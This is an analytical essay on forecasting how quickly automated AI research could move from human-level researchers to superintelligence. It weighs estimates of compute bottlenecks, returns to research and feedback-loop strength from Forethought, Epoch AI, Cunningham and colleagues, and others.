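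There is some reason to doubt the baseline. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. The baseline also depends on how compute is priced. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but a different pricing method lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line.

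The alternative has the weaker data, however. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute in every company and every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The data therefore can't show how companies responded when they could run more or fewer experiments.

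The ratio depends on definitions. A ratio of one-third matches the $1 billion and $3 billion figures in OpenAI's investor documents, but Epoch AI's breakdown implies that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research computing as on final runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

So the study doesn't give a value of σ for the formula, but it does show that what would matter most is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, draw the same conclusion and call the evidence on compute mixed. They also point out that better algorithms don't remove the problem by themselves. An algorithm that halves the compute an experiment needs also lets the company train a model with twice the effective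 compute, so a test at nearly full scale still uses as large a share of the chips.

### What people inside the companies expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, with experiment compute growing at its usual rate. Most named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main constraint, and one said a shortage of chips was already delaying experiments. They thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast.

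These guesses can be converted into rough values of σ. If λ is 0.5, having 30 times as many researchers increases research labour by a factor of about 5.48 (the square root of 30). Thinking 30 times faster multiplies that by the full 30, because duplicated work doesn't reduce the gain from speed, so the total is about 164 times as much labour. With equal weights, a speed-up of 2 implies that σ is about 0.5, and a speed-up of 20 implies that it is about 1.2. So five people who all expected compute to be a bottleneck disagreed about whether σ is above or below 1.

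A more recent disagreement covers part of the same range. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that doubling overall progress would require a rise in labour productivity about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean roughly a 40-fold acceleration of labour, but guesses that about 5-fold would be enough. With equal weights, 40-fold implies a σ of about 0.5 and 5-fold implies about 0.75. Both values are probably too low for algorithmic research alone, because overall progress also includes gains from buying more chips, and faster researchers don't speed up those gains.

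OpenAI's reporting fits the view that chips are scarce. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to that work fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, but OpenAI had bought many more chips by then, so this isn't evidence that AI agents got more out of each chip.

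### Getting more from each experiment

Better researchers might learn more from the same chips. The people Forethought interviewed suggested that automated researchers could remove subtle bugs, watch every run and stop the unpromising ones early. One interviewee thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better ones would help a lot. Another thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve on their choices.

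Abundant labour would help most with small experiments, because writing the code for one often takes longer than running it. A company with that labour could run many more of them with little extra compute. Whether this helps depends on how well the results carry over to large models. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this in their alternative version. If researchers can predict a method's full-scale performance from runs a thousandth of the size, the compute for one full-scale run is enough for a thousand useful experiments.

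The number of useful experiments researchers get from each chip doesn't affect the estimate of σ if it stays constant, but automated researchers might be able to raise it. In the invented company at σ = 0.5, getting ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips would lift research effort from 2 to about 17. Skill at experiments has the same effect in the formula as extra chips, so a low σ limits the speed-up only if the new researchers are no better at experimenting than the old ones. The assumption that they are no better may be the most important one in the calculation, and someone who simply counts copies never has to state it.

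Some evidence suggests that the factor can rise. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. A good enough prediction makes an experiment unnecessary. Some research also needs little compute, such as fine-tuning existing models or writing better software for agents to use.

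But Forethought's interviewees gave examples of methods that fail in small tests and work in large ones. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method behind modern chatbots in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. It may not improve GPT-2, but it works on the much larger GPT-3, so a researcher who had tried it only on GPT-2 might have discarded it.

Current agents may design experiments too poorly to benefit much from more compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave a coding agent eight research tasks on ordinary research chips, then repeated them on a set of much more powerful ones. The average review score of its papers went from 4.51 to 4.26, so the better hardware brought no improvement, which the study attributes to poor experiment design. Compute may become the bottleneck only once agents design good experiments.

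### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers can learn little more about these questions from past statistics and should run experiments instead. To find out how far compute limits progress, they would give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. If groups with a tenth of the chips did nearly as well, labour could largely replace compute. They would also measure how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms, and test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A full version of that last test would need a frontier-scale training run, which very few organisations can afford.

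No company has published a randomised trial of compute budgets. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed one among the data they wanted from AI companies, but acknowledged that it would be expensive. They suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of human researchers. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that doubling the researchers would achieve almost nothing but doubling both would double progress, this would point to a low σ.

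METR ran a related test on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train faster. It compared the cost of improvements made by people, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, with the cost of those made by AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, sooner than the returns to spending on people. The agents' spending covered both thinking and experiments, and adding more of both stopped helping, which suggests that these agents lacked good ideas more than chips. But the test can't provide a value for σ, because it didn't separate the two costs and the agents' results came from a single run.

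The proposal to compare small and large training runs has progressed further, and the results suggest another way that research depends on compute.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

An earlier analysis estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed modern features from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and then compared it with an LSTM, the type that Transformers replaced. Together, the changes they tested made training only about 8 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested brought the total to 76 times.

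Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extended this trend to the compute budgets of 2023, the total gain from all the algorithms was about 3,360-fold.

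On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes, the move to Transformers and a correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more training data. Both are worth much more in large training runs than in small ones. For a very small model, all the algorithms of the period might bring only a 20-fold gain, which is smaller than the hardware gain from ten years of Moore's law.

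The exact figures are uncertain because the largest models in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than those of 2023, and extrapolating that far magnifies any small error in the trend. Gundlach and colleagues find that the two changes still account for most of the gain when they raise or lower the difference between the trends by a quarter. But their study stops at 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reasoning models that followed. They cite one estimate that those models brought gains equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. It is unknown whether those gains also depend on scale.

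If future algorithms followed this pattern, researchers at a company with a fixed supply of chips might overlook the best ideas, because these would seem unremarkable in small tests. Even if they found one, it might be worth little until the company had enough computing power for a larger training run.

The pattern also makes past progress a poor guide to future progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and need about half the compute of ordinary Transformers at any size. If a company trained a larger one every year without changing the design, its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. An apparent gain in algorithmic efficiency may therefore come from buying more chips, without any new ideas.

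Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model. The usual assumption is that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T:

capability = A × T

If so, doubling either has the same effect. In their alternative, algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a company starts with A = 100 and T = 100, so that capability is 10,000 in both models. Its automated researchers then make the algorithms ten times as good. In the usual model, capability rises tenfold, to 100,000. In the alternative, it stays at 10,000, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 100. If the company then triples its training compute, capability in the alternative model rises ninefold, to 90,000, because the extra chips also let it use some of the earlier improvement in algorithms. In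 that model, the company's progress would depend on how fast it bought chips, however good its researchers were.

Cunningham and colleagues caution that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because the supply of compute was growing. Companies that expected to have several times as many chips the next year had little reason to look for methods that worked best on a fixed number. If compute had been scarce, researchers would have had no use for algorithms that needed more of it, and no way to test them. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of compute might concentrate on getting more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

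Epoch AI describes something similar at companies with fewer chips, where the shortage pushes researchers to try risky ideas that could save a great deal of compute. It cites the methods of the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples of what such companies can invent. These companies are also less able to test whether their ideas work at large scale. Their record shows that researchers adapt to scarcity, but it doesn't establish how far a large automated workforce could get on a fixed supply of compute.

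The leading companies haven't had to find out, because their supply of computing power keeps growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The company has since committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times its total computing budget for 2025. Calculations that hold compute fixed isolate the automated researchers' contribution, but a company that automated its research during such an expansion would have many more chips for testing and using new algorithms.

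## Testing whether the feedback loop sustains itself

With equal weights on labour and compute, the invented company's research effort rises between 2-fold and 20-fold on the day its automated researchers start work. Its progress after that depends on whether each improvement in the algorithms adds research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

### Deriving the test

Most attempts to settle this start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

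Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the amount by which it rises per unit of time, and R is research effort. The parallel exponent λ allows for duplicated work, so R here means effort before any such allowance. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

If R stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips every year.

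Automated researchers change the equation because their number depends on A. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ ÷ β is greater than 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.25. When efficiency doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 1.41 (2 to the power 0.5), and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 1.32 (2 to the power 0.4). Progress therefore speeds up by 7% with each doubling. If β were 1 instead, r would be 0.5 and the growth rate would fall by 29% with each doubling.

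The return to research, r, is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, so forecasters can estimate it before anyone automates research. When efficiency grows at a constant rate, the gain from growing effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency quadruples in the time it takes effort to double, r is 2.

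In an example by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, which makes r about 1.7. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit within eight months. Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this infinity comes from treating the loop as continuous. In reality, someone has to find each improvement, build it into a model and put the model to work. If that cycle can't get shorter than some minimum time, efficiency can still grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite by a particular date. An r above 1 therefore implies accelerating progress without implying a literal singularity. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different quantity that passes 1 at the same point.)

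The test also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Suppose experiment compute is fixed, labour and compute have equal weights, and σ is 1. Doubling the number of copies then raises research effort by only 41%, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If the better algorithms also halve the compute that each experiment needs, effort doubles and the threshold returns to 1.

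### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, mostly from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

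Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to frontier AI, and the 90% range for r there is 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for language models. Eth and Davidson then adjusted for progress that these studies miss. Better fine-tuning and running models faster multiply the gains from better training, and accounting for this might double r. Entirely new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess was that r is between 1 and 4.

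The data are weak, especially on research effort. Epoch AI approximated effort by the number of researchers in a field, which ignores changes in their ability and in the computing power they had. The figure for algorithms in general is even less reliable. It comes from dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer-science degrees. But nearly half of the algorithm families in that dataset hardly improved, so the median family ranks just above a large group with almost no improvement. A slightly different selection of algorithms could have brought the estimate of r close to zero.

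A deeper problem is that computing power grew throughout the period, and each increase in scale may have brought new easy discoveries. To account for a fixed number of chips, Eth and Davidson lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range in which progress could either speed up or fade.

They do expect r to fall eventually, because algorithms on fixed hardware must have some limit. They doubt that the limit lies just above human level, since a company will probably train the first fully automated researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood. That suggests a lot of room for improvement, though it doesn't show how hard the improvements would be to find.

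In a newer estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects that in Jones's model, enough first-year computer-science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes efficiency, the research output a chip supplies on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Progress accelerates only if the return is above 1 for both, because efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks that only people can do, and capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks.

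Tadepalli estimates the return at 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The loop becomes self-sustaining in 49% of simulations that draw values from these ranges. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. When simulations are ranked by this rate, an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

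The 49% figure doesn't account for any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so it is probably too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. It still helps show which evidence is relevant. If the interval starts when AI can already replace every researcher, few human-only tasks remain, and whether the loop sustains itself depends on the efficiency return. That return is the one closest to r, and its estimate is barely above 1.

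### Measuring the loop before full automation

Cunningham and colleagues developed a test for the present, while people still do much of the research. They don't assume that effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Instead, they split that link into two parts that a company could measure:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

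The return to research is r. Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity after a 1% change in another. If a 1% gain in efficiency led to 1% more research effort, the two responses would multiply to 1, and the condition would be that r exceeds 1.

To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort triples too, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. These assumptions make r equal to 1.

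Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Models have gained about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of 2.72 (the mathematical constant e). They assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as compute, and define capability as e raised to the power of the index, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%.

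The response of research effort to capability must then be greater than 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, which at that rate compound to roughly three times the research effort. With r at 1, that is just enough to triple efficiency again in the same time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

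The available evidence falls short of that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 along with its coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown any gain in engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold uplift. A 4-fold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the whole loop a strength of about 0.56 (1 × 0.087 × 6.5), a little over half of what it needs to sustain itself. Reaching the threshold would have required an uplift of almost 12-fold over those 16 points.

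Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their uplift, and point out that speeding up people's work raises research effort by a smaller proportion, because labour is only one of its inputs. The survey also asked about uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

The estimate of r matters at least as much. The tripling of efficiency is an estimate for pretraining alone, and Cunningham and colleagues list several others. Each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

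| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining of small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at frontier scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the reported 9% would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. That isn't a good reason to think it now does, because research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for coding suggests this. If effort is growing faster while efficiency grows at the same rate, r is lower. But the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on an input that nobody has measured well.

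### Why the loop may be getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues expect research effort to respond more strongly to gains in capability as models improve. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because a model that can barely write a sentence is no use to a researcher, even if much better than the last one. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

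An average over 16 points can hide such a trend. If the uplift had risen from 2-fold to 4-fold over only the last four points, each of those points would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold.

The model also suggests a reason for the rise. For a company that spends its money efficiently, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by the degree to which better models can substitute for more copies. One pair of older studies implies a value of 0.15 to 0.3 for this substitution factor. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, and at the low end of the range even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes this share, but it is likely to rise as AI takes over more of the work, and the loop would strengthen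 in proportion.

The calculation includes only improvements that make models cheaper to train. Improvements that make them cheaper to run add a second loop, because the same budget can then run more copies of the existing model. The two loops together could pass the threshold even if neither does alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is currently weak, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT test soon stopped benefiting from extra spending.

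Companies also learn from one another. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev calculates a "reproduction number" for AI progress, like the one used for epidemics. When it is above 1, each gain leads to larger gains in the next cycle. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other through published research, staff who change jobs or shared tools. Their combined number is 1.1. An estimate for a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

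### When AI pays for more chips

All of these tests hold computing power fixed, but better AI also earns money that can pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model of the whole economy. The model has a technological loop, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

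In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Hardware research may have especially high returns. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimate that r was about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, although they suspect it is somewhat too high.

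The strengths of the feedback loops add up, so together they could sustain themselves even if the software loop is too weak by itself. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, economic loops need to contribute only 0.44 to bring the total to 1. In one economic loop, which doesn't involve better algorithms, a company uses revenue from a more capable model to buy chips and train an even more capable one. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already, though investors still supply most of the money that leading AI companies spend.

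But economic loops are slow because they require building data centres, power plants and chip factories. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of economic output to pay for this construction as one of the main reasons to doubt an acceleration. The six-year figure is also the time to a mathematical singularity in a simple simulation, not a forecast of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The result is better evidence that progress could eventually accelerate than that it would do so within months of full automation.

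### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That gap is plausible for today's loop. If labour has a third of the weight in research effort, a 4-fold uplift in people's work leaves the loop about 5 times too weak, and a 2-fold uplift about 11 times.

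The gap would matter less if it closed quickly. Suppose a company now spends 5% of its research budget on running AI. If full automation raised that to 50%, research effort would respond ten times as strongly to gains in capability, even if r stayed the same. Naam's figure is therefore good evidence that an explosion isn't already under way, but weaker evidence that one won't happen once AI can do all of the research. He argues that even fully autonomous self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, and the low estimates of r support that claim.

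*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) lists Naam's other reasons: AI can still automate only short pieces of research, progress needs exponentially more money and compute, and AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. The pieces of research AI can automate have been getting longer, and human-level AI would by definition have overcome most of this limit. β already represents the need for exponentially more resources, which would stop the acceleration only if AI could not supply enough of the extra effort itself. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, but r could still be above or below 1 if so.

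As for the missing acceleration, METR reported in November 2026, after Naam wrote, that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of it. But neither a steady trend nor a faster one would show whether the loop sustains itself. Burtsev shows that a loop can pass the threshold well before the pace of progress visibly changes, because it amplifies gains very slowly at first. A company can also make rapid progress with a weak loop by adding people and chips. A better test is whether each generation of models adds more to research than the one before, after accounting for how much harder the research has become.

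Naam himself expects AI to progress very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find, an effect that β represents in Jones's model. The estimates of r are attempts to find out whether this effect is strong enough to stop the feedback loop from sustaining itself. Thorstad has three further objections.

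One objection is that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential step. If AI speeds up ten parts of research but not the eleventh, the eleventh soon takes up nearly all the time. Tadepalli sets a separate condition on capability for this reason. The reply is that AI can keep taking over the slow steps, but Davidson and Halperin's result holds only if it does so fast enough. Experiments are the step that automation is least likely to remove, so the objection is strongest where σ is low.

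Another objection is that physical limits will halt growth, since engineers can't shrink transistors forever and computing needs energy and money. However, a feedback loop that runs on better software can continue for a while on existing chips. Software improvement has a limit too, but if progress accelerated until AI was far above human level, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence would still be short.

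Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs, because exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance on tasks such as chess. Ord explains that the chess example is ambiguous because playing strength can be measured on two scales, and neither is the correct one. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure, in which a player twice as strong has twice the odds of winning. Chess programs that improve linearly in Elo therefore improve exponentially in those odds.

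The test avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. The Epoch index shows the pattern Thorstad describes, with each doubling of compute adding the same 4.5 points. These linear gains are enough for progress to accelerate if each point increases the amount of research a company can do by 20%, but not if it increases it by only 5%.

### Acceleration in some abilities only

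Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve everything AI does, because it needs only the abilities that help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI can practise most easily on tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster or proving a theorem, and a company can measure the AI's progress on them within hours. Judging a business strategy or a medical treatment may take years and require data that no one has collected.

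Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues on similar grounds that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An AI company might improve its benchmark scores faster and faster without its models gaining the general abilities the scores were supposed to indicate.

In that case, what *AI 2027* calls a superintelligent AI researcher might arrive soon after full automation, while superintelligence at every cognitive task might arrive much later.

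The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, gives a reason to expect at least the narrow acceleration. AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, has answers that people can check. Broad abilities might follow if the narrow system discovered a method that let models learn new tasks from very few examples, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. A company with such a method would need much less data for the abilities that are hard to check. Nobody has shown that this narrow research leads to such discoveries.

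### Spurts that end

A loop can also pass the test for a time and then fail it. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen if AI improved only some of the algorithms used in training. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. Progress would look explosive to the people working on that part, but overall efficiency could at most double unless AI also began to improve the other part.

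Some algorithms have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already reaches half of their theoretical maximum speed, further research can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help first with this kind of code, because it is easy to test, and later with new architectures, where the possible gains are larger but tests are slow and expensive. Estimates of r based on the early gains from automated research could therefore be too high.

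Burtsev reaches a similar result for research as a whole. In one version of his model, each research paradigm has a limit, and progress gets harder as AI approaches it. The reproduction number may be well above 1 midway to the limit, but it always falls below 1 near the limit. A new paradigm could move the limit and start another spurt. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast a spurt can be. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers the company runs.

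In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert predicts that the feedback loop will weaken. He expects models to become central to their own development, but he also expects friction and repeated work to increase as companies add more agents and compute. As a result, he thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

A temporary spurt could still raise capabilities a lot. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 15 points to the capabilities index, nearly as many as separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8. If superintelligence were 15 points above the first automated researchers, a spurt of that size would reach it even if progress slowed afterwards. The company would need a ten-thousandfold gain if the gap were 60 points.

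## Turning the estimates into a length of time

Three factors determine how long the interval lasts: the initial speed-up, how many times algorithmic efficiency must double between the two milestones, and how the time per doubling changes.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has been tripling every year, which means it doubles every 7.6 months. A speed-up of 2 cuts the first doubling to 3.8 months. If each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, the time for n doublings is:

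months = (7.6 ÷ speed-up) × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1))

In Jones's growth model, q = 2^(β−λ), which is below 1 whenever the return to research, r, is above 1.

Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold. The time they take, in months, is:

| Initial speed-up | q = 0.9 | q = 1 | q = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 38 | 99 |
| 8 | 6 | 9.5 | 25 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |

The distance to superintelligence affects the estimate far more when q is high. At a speed-up of 8, needing twenty doublings instead of ten adds about two months if q is 0.9, but almost thirteen years if q is 1.2. A forecaster who is confident that progress will keep accelerating can therefore work with a rough estimate of how many doublings superintelligence requires, but one who expects progress to slow down needs a more precise estimate.

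The shortest time in the table, 2.5 months, is probably unrealistic. The last doubling would take less than five days, and no company could train a new frontier model that quickly.

### How a compute shortage changes the answer

The table treats the speed-up and q as independent, but a shortage of experiment compute affects both. If labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the invented company's research effort starts almost at its ceiling of 2. Additional copies then do almost nothing to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If β is 0.4, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last.

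The value of q therefore has to account for compute limits. A forecaster can't combine a twofold ceiling on research effort with a q of 0.9 unless experiment compute grows or the company keeps finding ways to get more useful experiments from the same chips.

With λ at 0.5, β at 0.4 and a fixed supply of chips, the company's results are:

| σ | Initial speed-up | q | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
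| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.32 | 15 years |
| 1 | 7.9 | 1.11 | 16 months |
| 2 | 20 | 0.97, falling to 0.94 | 3 months |

The number of copies, their speed and the difficulty of finding ideas are the same in every row. Only σ differs, and the evidence doesn't settle which row is right.

The fifteen-year figure is too long for any company that keeps buying chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and the paper attributes half of the progress to each. At that rate, extra chips alone would provide ten doublings in about six years, or three years when combined with better algorithms, even without any speed-up from automation.

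If superintelligence is ten doublings away and recent growth continues, reaching it would take about three years without automation, and it is unclear how much automation would shorten that. Growth in chips might slow, because each tenfold increase costs far more than the last.

### How many doublings superintelligence needs

Nobody has measured this distance, but we can get a rough sense of it from what similar increases produced in the past. Forethought points out that three years of progress, or about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. Another three years separated that version from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

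The paper also uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold increase might do for automated researchers. A company could run a thousand times as many of them, each thinking four times as fast. Each would also surpass the top human expert at research by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

*AI 2027* requires only twice that gap for a superintelligent AI researcher. A millionfold increase is twenty doublings, so if each doubling widened the lead over the top expert by the same amount, about thirteen doublings would be enough. This suggests that ten doublings is the right order of magnitude when starting from top-expert level, though perhaps a little low. The estimate covers only skill at AI research, and superintelligence at every cognitive task might be further away.

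Algorithms must also have that much room to improve. Forethought starts from the estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 calculations during a lifetime of learning. If a company used 10^28 calculations to train its first automated researchers, human learning would be 10,000 times as efficient as theirs. Because both figures are uncertain, the paper uses a range of a hundredfold to a millionfold for the possible improvement.

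Human learning is itself some way from the limit. The brain has around 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, far less than would be efficient for an artificial network of that size. People also spend little of their lives studying AI research, and the material they study could be much better. The brain sends signals slowly and can't use some of the learning methods that computers can. Davidson and Houlden guess that overcoming these shortcomings could bring a further gain of 10^4 to 10^10.

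The total is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, or roughly 20 to 53 doublings. Even the low end exceeds the ten or thirteen doublings that superintelligence might need. But the whole range is far beyond anything researchers have achieved, since the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is less than three orders of magnitude. Several of the factors are also little more than guesses.

### Forethought's simulations

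Davidson and Houlden simulate a company in which 30 AI copies replace each researcher and every copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. They hold the supply of chips fixed and set σ at 1. The simulation draws its inputs from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, after allowing for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
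| Doublings of research pace per doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Their rule for successive doublings is q = 2^(β−λα), where α is the weight on labour. With the median inputs, q starts at about 0.97. The return to research then falls steadily, reaching zero at the limit, so progress starts to slow about a sixth of the way to the limit.

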